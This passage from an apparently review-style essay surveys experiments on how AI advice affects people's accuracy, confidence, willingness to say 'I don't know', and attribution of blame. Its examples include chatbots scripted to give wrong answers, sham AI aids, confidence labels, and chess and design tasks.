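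The definition is about how people think, but the count is based only on their answers. Someone who works through the problem, makes the usual mistake and then sees the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered. This probably happened often, because people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong and the chatbot's wrong answers were the common ones. Shaw and Nave didn't ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, so they can't say how often the chatbot changed someone's mind. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot did harm.

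Participants rated their overall confidence once, at the end. It averaged 65.3% among people working alone and 77.0% among those with the chatbot. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, average accuracy with it was roughly 51%. Confidence was about 12 points higher with the chatbot and accuracy 5 points higher, so overconfidence grew from about 20 points to about 26. The gain in accuracy justified nearly half of the rise in confidence, and most of the overconfidence was present without the chatbot.

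People were also slow to notice how often the chatbot had misled them. By chance, some participants got more wrong answers from it than others. Each extra wrong answer should have lowered a participant's accuracy by about 5.6 points (the gap between 71.0% and 31.5%, divided by seven questions). Confidence fell by only 1.1 points per extra wrong answer, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 0.6.

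### Incentives, feedback and confidence in each answer

In Study 2, which had 485 participants, a 30-second limit on each question made people less accurate but did not clearly change how selectively they followed the chatbot. Study 3 tested whether people would do better with a reason to be careful. Half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. At a random point, everyone had to answer one question without the chatbot.

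| Study 3 | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People with incentives and feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers, and Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduces cognitive surrender. But these people also solved far more problems alone, and wrong answers are easy to reject if you already know the right one. Compared with each group's unaided accuracy, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 19 points in the group with incentives and 12 points in the group without, while correct advice raised it by 17 and 26 points. Overall, the chatbot raised accuracy by 7 points in the group without incentives. In the group with them, accuracy was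 63.3% with the chatbot and 64.2% without it, probably because the chatbot was right only half the time and had little to offer people who did better than that alone. These comparisons are rough, because each person answered only one question unaided. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the incentives from that of the feedback.

Participants in Study 3 rated their confidence in each answer before receiving any feedback on it. Their ratings averaged 77.5% when the chatbot was unavailable and 82.2% when it was available. Accuracy rose by almost as much, from about 53% to 56%, so average overconfidence hardly changed.

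People were about 82% confident in their answers whether the chatbot was right or wrong, but they got 74.4% of questions right when it gave correct answers and 37.7% when it gave wrong ones. They were therefore overconfident by 8 points when the chatbot was right and by 44 when it was wrong. Their confidence somewhat predicted their accuracy, with the odds of a correct answer rising by 22% for every 10 points of confidence, but it didn't indicate when the chatbot was wrong.

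Participants may have been reasoning sensibly from what they knew. They could not see the hidden instructions, and someone used to chatbots would expect one to solve a short arithmetic puzzle. An ideal decision maker with that belief would also follow the chatbot until there was enough evidence that it was unreliable. Shaw and Nave themselves say that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. "Surrender" is therefore a loaded name for behaviour that often works well outside the laboratory.

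### Saying "I don't know"

People outside a laboratory can also decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments, with 3,132 people, that tested whether a chatbot makes people less willing to do so. They call declining to answer "judgement suspension", and included blank answers, nonsensical answers and statements such as "I don't know".

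Every participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. They used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which was wrong almost every time, and never told participants its name. The model was easy to build into the survey, and its errors let them study what people do when an unreliable answer is available. When they tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

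In the versions with stakes, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer. They should therefore have answered only when they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot | 36% | 6% | – | – |
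| 1b: recorded chatbot answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: stakes, with a reminder on every question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With the chatbot available, people almost stopped declining to answer. They answered more questions but got fewer right, so the chatbot must have led them to get some questions wrong that they would have answered correctly on their own. In Study 2 without stakes, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. People without the chatbot were about as confident as they were accurate.

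Financial stakes helped a little. They reduced the number of times people consulted the chatbot, out of six, from 5.44 to 4.93 in Study 2 and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. People with the chatbot also got more answers right when money was involved, and in Studies 3 and 4 they declined to answer about 6 percentage points more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the chatbot would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Even with stakes, people with the chatbot answered far too often. Based on the Study 2 figures, they would have lost an average of 6.4 cents per question, compared with 1.3 cents for people without it.

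Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, the results can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. However, participants didn't know this and got no feedback on their performance. Someone who believes a chatbot is right three quarters of the time should use its answer instead of declining, and the average confidence of 76 suggests that many people believed something like this. On this reading, they overestimated the chatbot and then made a reasonable decision.

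The effect of stakes complicates this explanation. If people had thought the chatbot was right three quarters of the time, they should have consulted it at least as often when money was at stake. They consulted it less, so they may have had more doubts than their ratings showed and acted on them only when errors could cost them money. Asking people to bet on the chatbot's answers, or to estimate its accuracy before they start, would help separate these explanations. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't test whether people stop saying "I don't know" when the advice is usually right. Answering more often would be an improvement in that case.

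### Confidence in oneself and in the chatbot

A person who copies a chatbot's answer about a turtle in a film and rates their confidence in it at 76 is probably expressing confidence in the chatbot, since they may not remember the film. In Study 1, Fernandes and colleagues asked people separately about their confidence in the chatbot and in themselves, before and after the test.

| Estimated number right, out of 20 | Before | After |
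|---|---|---|
| By the participant without AI | 11.64 | 11.61 |
| By the participant with AI | 15.96 | 16.50 |
| By the AI alone | 16.54 | 17.74 |

Using ChatGPT did not change people's estimates of their own unaided ability, which were about two questions higher than unaided people scored. They overrated ChatGPT by more, expecting it to get nearly 18 questions right alone when it averaged 13.65, and they thought it would have done better without them. So they seem to have overestimated their joint score more because they overrated ChatGPT than because they took credit for its work, and most of the overestimate was there before they started. At least for these users, this is evidence against Koch's suggestion that people judge their own ability by what they produce with an aid. However, some participants may have repeated their earlier estimates, which would hide a small change.

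In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied the same distinction in a task with no single right answer. People planned four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after planning each one. Everyone received the same advice from GPT-4, from which the researchers had secretly removed one important step.

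In Study 1, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and they did so for 81% of the events. They asked for it more often when they were more confident in the AI and less often when they were more confident in themselves, as the confidence-versus-trust rule predicts. Afterwards, self-confidence rose most among people who had declined the advice. But since these people had chosen to work alone, they may have differed from the others from the start.

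Study 2 removed that choice. The researchers randomly assigned 146 people to receive advice on the second and third events and 154 to plan everything alone. Advice raised confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Colombatto and colleagues also conclude that it raised self-confidence, but the evidence for this is much weaker. On average, people were equally confident in themselves after planning with or without advice. Advice did make their final self-confidence ratings depend less on their initial ones. People who started out unsure of themselves ended up slightly more confident than similar people without advice, and people who started out sure ended up slightly less confident. This result was barely statistically significant. People who copied more of the advice were more confident in themselves afterwards, but the researchers did not randomly assign how much people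 copied.

Before planning the fourth event, which everyone did alone, people who had received advice earlier were no more confident in themselves than people who hadn't. This differs from Ward's finding that, after using Google, people expect to know more without the internet. Two rounds of advice may be too few to change how people see themselves, and people may see little connection between planning a dinner party and planning a recruitment event. A closer comparison with Ward's work would have people answer factual questions with a chatbot and then predict their score on similar questions without it.

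The advice made plans more complete but also made people more likely to miss what it left out. In Study 1, the missing step appeared in 15% of the plans that people wrote with the advice and in 30% of the others. In Study 2, the researchers removed three steps from the advice. People who saw the advice included 18% of those steps, compared with 25% for people who didn't, but their plans covered more of the steps in a model answer (56% compared with 44%). GPT-4 did the scoring, which may have favoured text that GPT-4 had written. Even so, people often left gaps in the advice unfilled. More than half of the Study 1 plans that people wrote after requesting advice were very similar to the AI's text.

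It is unclear whether advice also makes people worse at judging how good their plans are. In Study 1, among people who asked for advice, those who had been more confident in themselves wrote slightly less complete plans. But when the researchers assigned advice at random, the advice did not measurably change how self-confidence related to completeness.

### Why the experiments give such different amounts of overconfidence

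All the experiments except the planning task have a percentage of correct answers to compare with confidence. The confidence figures below for Fernandes and colleagues are people's estimated scores as percentages.

| Experiment | Chatbot's accuracy | Correct: alone → with chatbot | Confidence: alone → with chatbot | Overconfidence: alone → with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues, Study 2 | 68% | 49% → 67% | 68% → 86% | 20 → 19 points |
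| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | about 50% | 46% → 51% | 65% → 77% | 20 → 26 points |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | about 50% | 53% → 56% | 78% → 82% | 25 → 26 points |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2, no stakes | near zero | 28% → 10% | 30% → 76% | 2 → 66 points |

Participants' confidence when using a chatbot was between 76% and 86% in every experiment, although the chatbots' accuracy ranged from almost 0% to 68%. People seem to start with a fairly fixed idea of how good chatbots are and learn little about the one they are using. If so, their overconfidence depends mostly on how often the researchers' chatbot is wrong. The tasks and the confidence questions differed between experiments, so part of the similarity in confidence may be coincidence.

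The average overconfidence that Fernandes and colleagues measured is the closest to real use because ChatGPT made its own mistakes, but it applies to one model on one test. Shaw and Nave set the error rate themselves, so their averages are weak evidence about everyday chatbots. But because they chose at random which answers would be wrong, they could show that people's confidence barely responded to the chatbot's errors. The 66 points in the film experiment come from a chatbot that was almost always wrong, so they would be a poor estimate for a better model.

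The experiments also differ in how well people judged themselves without help. People answering logic questions and trick puzzles alone were already overconfident by 20 to 25 points, perhaps because a wrong answer to such a question can feel right. People trying to recall the colour of a turtle mostly knew that they didn't know the answer, and they could decline to give one. A chatbot's wrong answer may therefore harm self-assessment most on questions of fact, where people would otherwise have recognised that they didn't know.

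## Experiments that vary how capable or certain the aid appears

The chatbot experiments suggest that people start with a fairly fixed idea of how good an aid is. To find out where such beliefs come from, researchers can vary how capable or certain an aid seems while controlling how often it is right.

### Sham aids

The simplest version of this experiment uses an aid that does nothing. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, in which people solved word puzzles. In some conditions, participants believed that an AI was adapting the puzzles to them, but there was no AI and the difficulty never changed. They expected to do better with the AI, and still believed this after the task. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, though they may have already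 known they were good at word puzzles.

In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) tested whether a sham device makes people take more risks. Thirty people wore a cap that records brain activity and played a game in which they briefly saw cards face up, then turned them over after a shuffle to win or lose points. The researchers told them that the device would play inaudible sounds to sharpen their thinking and help them follow the cards, but it played no sounds. After using the device, people still believed it helped them, and those who expected more from it took more risks.

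The game was rigged, so skill at following the cards made no difference. *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*, a summary from the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports that players almost never turned over a losing card. That probably made it easy for players to keep their belief in the enhancement, because nothing in the game could contradict it.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, measured what people expected from a sham AI and how they performed. A letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants chose which of two letters it had been. They believed an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress, which it supposedly read from electrodes on their fingers. Each person did 200 trials with the sham AI on and 200 with it off.

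On average, the 64 participants estimated that they would get, or had got, 142 of 200 answers right with the AI on and 130 with it off. They actually got roughly 180 right either way (90.07% and 89.35%). They credited the AI with about 13 extra right answers when the difference was one or two, and they underestimated their own performance by about 40 or 50. An overall measure of overconfidence would have shown only that they underestimated their performance.

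Kloft and colleagues attribute the small improvement, and responses that were 7 milliseconds faster, to the expectation of help. But belief in the AI may not be the cause. When the researchers revealed the deception, only 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in the AI, and the change in speed was no larger for believers than for doubters. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a difference.

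Warnings had surprisingly little effect on expectations. About half the participants read that the AI was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse, yet they expected to benefit about as much as those who read praise of it. A follow-up with 90 people online suggests that some of them hadn't absorbed the warning. Everyone in the follow-up read the negative description, but only half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. That half expected about 3 more right answers with the AI than without it, which was not distinguishable from zero, while the others expected about 20 more. The people who had to pass the questions still expected the AI to make them faster and slightly better overall.

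### How confident a machine seems

An aid can also seem certain without displaying any sign of certainty. In the first of seven experiments in Colombatto and Fleming's *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), 113 people watched another person and a robot choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and judged how confident each was. The researchers generated both sets of choices from the same records of earlier participants, so the robot and the person were equally accurate and fast. Observers rated the robot's confidence at 54.18 out of 100 and the person's at 45.65.

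The gap appeared in most of the later versions:

| Experiment | Decision that participants watched | Machine's apparent confidence | Person's apparent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding a pattern, with human-like timing | 54 | 46 |
| 2 | Finding a pattern, with fast and regular timing | 64 | 52 |
| 3 | As in 2, with a "computer algorithm" and no pictures of either party | 57 | 48 |
| 4 | Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 63 | 59 |
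| 6 | Naming the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

The third experiment isolates the effect best because the two parties differed only in the labels researchers gave them. In the fifth, participants chose first and then received advice. They switched to the algorithm's answer more often than to the person's, although the two advisers were equally accurate.

Observers judged both people and machines to be more confident when they answered quickly, and usually when they answered correctly. Speed is a reasonable cue to a person's confidence, since people tend to slow down when they are unsure, but it could be misleading with software that takes about the same time on hard and easy questions.

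The result for emotions suggested that people attribute more confidence to machines on tasks they expect machines to do well. Colombatto and Fleming tested this in their seventh experiment. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and saw whether each answer was correct. Both algorithms were then right 65% of the time, and participants no longer saw which answers were correct. They rated the confidence of the algorithm with the better record at 58.88 and that of the other at 55.13. Since the researchers controlled the two records, this is good evidence that beliefs about accuracy affect how confident an aid seems.

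Those beliefs probably don't explain the whole gap between robots and people. In the seventh experiment, a 25-point difference in accuracy changed apparent confidence by less than 4 points, while the gap between robots and people in the first experiment was more than 8 points. Either participants assumed the robot was far more accurate than the person, or they also think of machines as confident for some other reason. Colombatto and Fleming lean towards a mixture of the two, because even when the task was reading emotions, participants did not judge people to be more confident overall than machines.

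Part of the gap that Colombatto and Fleming call an illusion is sensible. A participant who has seen one algorithm do better, and then gets no further feedback, can reasonably think it is still better. In the first experiment, the gap also narrowed as people watched the robot make mistakes. Thinking that a machine is confident also differs from thinking that it is right. People who saw more confidence in an agent tended to rate it as more trustworthy, but the correlation was only 0.23.

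### What a chatbot's wording conveys

Chatbot users can judge certainty from the text. Steyvers and colleagues compared users' confidence with the models' own probabilities. In their main comparison, 301 people each rated 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o, all now old models.

When users read the models' ordinary explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve was between 0.59 and 0.60 for the users' ratings, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of it never reached the users. Users who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the answers.

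Users also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions probably made this look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues spread the questions across all levels of model confidence, so many were hard for the models, which got between 50% and 63% right. Even a user with a realistic view of chatbots' usual accuracy would have been overconfident on this set. The choice of questions can't explain users' poor discrimination, however.

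A second set of experiments varied the wording and length of the explanations. Answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and users' confidence rose with each increase in stated certainty. Their confidence also rose with length, which they seem to have treated as a sign of quality. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones had 34, and the shortest version gave only the answer and the statement of certainty. The extra length did not help users tell right answers from wrong ones (the area under the curve was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the shortest).

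Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data, rather than a separate experiment, to estimate the effect of wording that always matched the model's internal confidence. Participants had seen wordings that varied independently of the model's confidence, and the researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. In this subset, users' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones than it had with the ordinary explanations. The effect in real use could be larger, because people might learn that the wording was informative, or smaller, if they stopped noticing a phrase that appeared in every answer.

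Better calibration did not lead to better decisions. Participants gave their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions, and matched wording did not make these more accurate. Participants usually had no better answer to replace a doubtful one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Researchers don't yet know why models write confident explanations for answers to which they assign low probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences rewards the long, detailed explanations that people like, and that once a model has produced an answer, it generates whatever text best fits that answer. Their experiments didn't test either idea.

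### When the aid displays a confidence score

Designers can avoid the ambiguity of prose by displaying a confidence score or label with each answer. But in a randomised experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that users' self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI displayed. The effect could persist after the AI was removed, and was weaker when users learned immediately whether each decision was right.

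It makes sense for users' confidence to move somewhat towards the aid's while they are using it. An aid's low confidence may be a sign that a question is hard, in which case users should be less sure of themselves too. A change that persists when users later decide alone is harder to justify. Alignment also makes it less useful to follow whichever party is more confident in each case. Once the user's confidence has moved towards the aid's, comparing the two reveals less about who is likely to be right.

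Self-confidence may change even before the aid gives any advice. *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* (Dolan, 2025), a news report, describes an experiment by Rémi Sanchez and colleagues in which 14 people judged moving dots with a supposed partner. When participants thought the partner was a machine, they were less confident in their first answers and changed them more often. Their accuracy was the same, and they had been told that both partners were equally good. With so few participants, the result is only suggestive.

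Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when displayed confidence is wrong. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice, which was right on half of the puzzles. On eight puzzles, right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence. On seven others, the labels were reversed. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles and by 2 points on the seven with reversed labels.

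The experiment compares confidence labels that perfectly separate right from wrong advice with labels that give higher confidence to wrong advice than to right advice. Fregosi and colleagues call the first group "calibrated" and the second "miscalibrated", but a well-calibrated aid would still be wrong on 40% of the answers it labels "60%".

The result mainly shows that people follow advice labeled high-confidence and reject advice labeled low-confidence. The measure of how readily people abandoned a right answer for a wrong one was 0.46 both for miscalibrated advice and for high-confidence advice, and 0.14 both for calibrated advice and for low-confidence advice. The figures match because they describe the same puzzles, since wrong advice labeled high-confidence is miscalibrated by definition.

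Rejecting good advice probably caused most of the loss in accuracy. In a pilot test, people working alone got only about 26% of the puzzles right, so they had few correct answers for bad advice to spoil and many wrong ones for good advice to fix. People who started with a wrong answer rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted it when it had a low label, but accepted it more often than not when it had a high label. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the two groups of puzzles may also have contributed.

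The confidence scores that real aids produce vary in quality. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people classify the same kind of distorted photographs as in the noisy-image experiment, first alone and then with one of three image-recognition networks. Some participants saw only the network's top answer, and others saw the green grid of probabilities.

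Showing confidence scores raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate network, enough to go from 70% correct to about 73%. It lowered the odds by 23% with the least accurate network, enough to go from 70% to about 64%, and made no significant difference with the middle one. Seeing the scores also made people change their answers more often with the worst network and less often with the best.

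Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the least accurate network misled people because its scores were also the most poorly calibrated. That network had received no extra training on distorted images. The experiment can't separate the effect of its poor calibration from that of its low accuracy. The display may have mattered in another way too, since the grid drew attention to several possible answers and the simpler version showed only one.

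### Honest confidence labels that didn't help

Even accurate labels can fail to improve decisions. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, adjusted for conditions such as rain. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students learned after every mission whether they and the aid had been right.

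About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the aid was right at exactly those rates. The table's last column combines the first two, weighted by how often the advice was right.

| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without labels | 88% | 73% | 84% |
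| Students with labels, all missions | 89% | 72% | 85% |
| – "somewhat confident" missions | 87% | 74% | 82% |
| – "highly confident" missions | 91% | 64% | 88% |

The students noticed the labels and were more willing to follow advice labeled "highly confident", which led them to accept more of the right advice but also more of the wrong advice. The labels made no significant difference to how well they told good advice from bad.

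All the students also did half of the missions with a more detailed display, which showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. Tatasciore and colleagues call this transparency. The detailed display raised overall accuracy by about four percentage points, and students decided about a second faster and found the work less demanding.

The improvement came almost entirely from students accepting more correct advice. They rejected about 72% of wrong recommendations with the basic display and 73% with the detailed one, although the detailed display often made the aid's error visible, for example through a missing symbol for rain. They may have used the detailed display more to confirm that a recommendation looked sensible than to search for mistakes. It also did not help them make better use of the confidence labels.

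### When a score can improve a decision

The labels could improve accuracy only slightly in the vehicle task because students already did it well. In practice missions without the aid, they were right about 83% of the time. If the aid's errors were independent of theirs, an ideal user with that ability would, by the signal-detection benchmark, be right about 86.5% of the time with an aid that is right 75% of the time. Knowing which recommendations are 90% likely to be right and which are 60% raises this only to about 88%. Such a small gain could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size, and the students didn't achieve all of it, because they shifted their readiness to accept advice between the two kinds of mission by only about 0.3, in the same units as d′, when the ideal shift was about 0.9.

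In the logic puzzles, by contrast, people were usually wrong when they worked alone, and on eight of the puzzles the label identified good advice perfectly, so they had much to gain from following it. The users of the language models also had much to gain, but a warning that an answer was doubtful didn't identify the right one. They might have benefited if they could have looked the answer up, asked someone or declined to answer. The people who accepted a chatbot's inventions about films could decline to answer, so an "I am not sure" from the chatbot might have helped them considerably, though nobody has tested this with those questions.

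A label is also more useful when it changes which answer is more likely to be right. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still worth following for someone with no opinion of their own, so in the vehicle task such a person should have followed the aid whatever the label. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low. Pilots who saw its current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Some said they always rejected low-confidence advice, which would usually have been correct but would also have meant rejecting the quarter of it that was right.

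Time may also matter. Tatasciore and colleagues note that alarms with several levels of certainty have helped people who were also doing a second task. Someone with no time to check an alarm has to rely on what it indicates. The students choosing vehicles had no other task and usually took about 11 of the 25 seconds allowed for each mission, so they could examine the evidence directly. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require giving the same labels to people with and without a second task. Even with spare time, people can't do without labels unless they know how to check the answer.

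If people adjust too little to accurate confidence scores, an aid might help them more by exaggerating its confidence, which could bring their reliance closer to the right level. Fregosi and colleagues describe work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which an AI that appeared more confident than it should have been sometimes improved people's decisions. However, an exaggerated score would mislead anyone who took it literally and make the aid's confident mistakes harder to resist.

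## Who gets blamed when a person and an aid make a mistake

Suppose a pharmacist accepts a wrong dose that a computer program recommended, and a patient falls ill. Both contributed to the error, because the program produced the wrong dose and the pharmacist failed to catch it. Responsibility depends on people's duties as well as on causes. Checking doses is the pharmacist's job, so the hospital may hold the pharmacist fully responsible. Neither judgment settles how much the pharmacist should now trust the program or their own skill. If the program has got thousands of doses right, one mistake should hardly lower the pharmacist's confidence in it, however serious the harm.

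Studies of blame often merge these three questions, but how people use an aid afterwards depends most on what they come to believe about themselves and the aid. People with a self-serving bias take credit for successes and blame failures on something else, so they would overrate themselves and give up on good aids too soon. People who blame themselves for an aid's errors would instead lose confidence in themselves and keep relying on a bad aid. Researchers have found some evidence of both tendencies.

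### How false beliefs misdirect blame

A person can reason correctly and still blame the wrong party. Suppose a person does one step of a sales forecast and an aid does the other, and the forecast fails if either step is wrong. After one failure, the person knows that exactly one step was wrong, but not which. The person errs 30% of the time and believes that the aid errs 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the person expects to be the only one at fault in 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of all forecasts, and the aid to be the only one at fault in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%. The person therefore takes 27/34, or 79%, of the blame.

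If the aid errs 60% of the time, the person alone is at fault in 12% of forecasts and the aid alone in 42%, so the person should take 22% of the blame when only one of them errs. The person took more than that because they overrated the aid, not because they were modest or got the arithmetic wrong.

This can start a cycle. At the true error rates, both steps are right only 28% of the time, so 72% of forecasts fail rather than the 37% the person expected. The person can't tell from the failures alone which step is worse than expected. If they are certain that the aid errs only 10% of the time, they must conclude that they themselves err 69% of the time. They might then let the aid do both steps. If it is as bad at their step as at its own, the success rate falls from 28% to 16%. The person then has no step of their own left to blame, so the cycle should end there, unless they blame how they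 used the aid, such as the instructions they gave it.

The same calculation can produce a self-serving pattern. Suppose the person errs 30% of the time and the aid 10%, but the person believes the figures are 5% and 20%. They will accept 17% of the blame for a failure when the right share is 79%, even if they have no wish to protect their self-image. *Blame the Player and the Game* describes a similar argument that ordinary inference under uncertainty could produce the pattern known as correspondence bias, the supposed tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. So to show that people assign blame unfairly, researchers need to know how often people thought each party made mistakes.

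### Self-blame in a chess experiment

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, report a cycle of this kind among 100 people solving chess puzzles. The accompanying dataset, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), describes the procedure. After three practice puzzles, each participant did 30 more. They chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion, chose a final move and received feedback on it. Then they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI.

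In *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (2023), the accuracy of the AI's suggestions fell from 80% to 20% at problem 20 for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other. Participants had no warning of the change.

Chong and colleagues combined the experiment with a quantitative model of how good and bad experiences change people's confidence in themselves and in the AI, and how both affect their decisions. They found that self-confidence, not confidence in the AI, determined whether people accepted its suggestions, and that people often blamed themselves wrongly and entered a "vicious cycle" of relying on a poor AI. *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, a project summary from the same Carnegie Mellon University laboratory, adds that poor AI performance lowered people's self-confidence. In this account, people who get bad results from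 bad suggestions conclude that they are playing badly and become more willing to accept the next bad suggestion.

The feedback may have helped keep the cycle going because it covered only the final move. Someone who gave up a good move for a bad suggestion would learn that the suggestion was bad, but not that their own move had been good.

However, the dataset lists ratings of confidence but not of blame, so the self-blame is an interpretation of how people's confidence changed. A fall in self-confidence after accepting a bad move can also be sensible. Although the error came from the AI, the player failed to spot it and has learned something about their own chess.

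The finding that only self-confidence mattered conflicts with the confidence-versus-trust rule, under which both beliefs should affect reliance. It also conflicts with the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, where beliefs about the AI's accuracy predicted acceptance better than self-confidence did. Chess may be unusual because most people know that computers play it extremely well. Participants' confidence in the AI may therefore have varied too little to predict reliance well, while their confidence in their own chess probably varied a lot. Researchers could check this in the published data.

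The laboratory's own follow-up supports the rule. Participants tried to design a truss, a framework of connected bars, that was as strong as possible for its weight, with suggestions from an AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University, confidence in the AI and self-confidence had opposite effects on how often designers accepted its suggestions. The AI's accuracy did not affect designers' self-confidence at first, but their self-confidence fell when that accuracy changed, whether the AI got better or worse. Self-blame for the AI's errors cannot easily explain why designers became less confident in themselves when the AI made fewer errors.

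Other research supports the link between low self-confidence and greater acceptance of advice. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), people accepted 16% of an AI's recommendations when their self-confidence was high. With low self-confidence, they accepted 39.8% even when the AI's stated accuracy was only 51%. The greater acceptance wasn't necessarily a mistake, since people may also have been less accurate when they felt unsure.

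Self-blame may also be harder to correct than blaming the aid. *Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases* (2021), a theoretical paper in economics, considers people who try to learn about themselves and their environment from the same results. Overconfident people blame the environment for their failures, so they keep trying new environments and eventually revise their view of themselves. Underconfident people can stay in a bad environment indefinitely. If an aid is part of the environment, people who wrongly blame it will drop it, work alone and perhaps discover their own limits, while those who wrongly blame themselves will keep it and may never find out how well they would do without it.

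### Taking credit and blaming luck

One of the more careful recent experiments on self-serving bias, reported in *Blaming luck, claiming skill* (Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), involved no aid. Participants tapped a cartoon mole that appeared on a touchscreen for less than a second, then received positive or negative feedback. During some periods the feedback depended on how close they had come to the mole's centre, and during others it was random. Participants did not know which was which. After every tap, they judged whether the feedback reflected their skill or chance, and rated their confidence in that judgement.

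The 51 people in the main analysis said "skill" significantly more often after positive feedback than after negative feedback. Positive feedback was weak evidence of skill, because people got it on 56% of taps when skill counted and 50% when it didn't. Someone who began with even odds and saw only the feedback should have raised the probability of "skill" to about 53% after positive feedback.

To find out where the bias came from, Okamoto and colleagues fitted a model that includes each person's own standard for how close to the centre a tap must be to count as good. People whose standard is too generous will expect praise for a poor tap and take criticism as a sign that the feedback is random. In the fitted model, part of the bias came from this distorted view of ability, as in the toy example, and part came from people giving more weight to positive feedback when they thought skill counted.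 People were also overconfident when they blamed chance, so they could not have relied on their confidence to detect their mistake.

*When success doesn't stick*, an account by one of the researchers, describes a related experiment in which people could blame a machine for bad results. Participants made estimates, such as an animal's weight, and learned how they compared with other people. On some trials, a computer agent might have altered the result, either an "angel" robot that could improve it or a "devil" robot that could worsen it. Participants with higher self-esteem were more likely to accept good results as their own and blame the robot for bad ones. Participants with lower self-esteem did not show this pattern. Results that people thought the robot had altered changed their expectations of their own performance about half as much as other results did.

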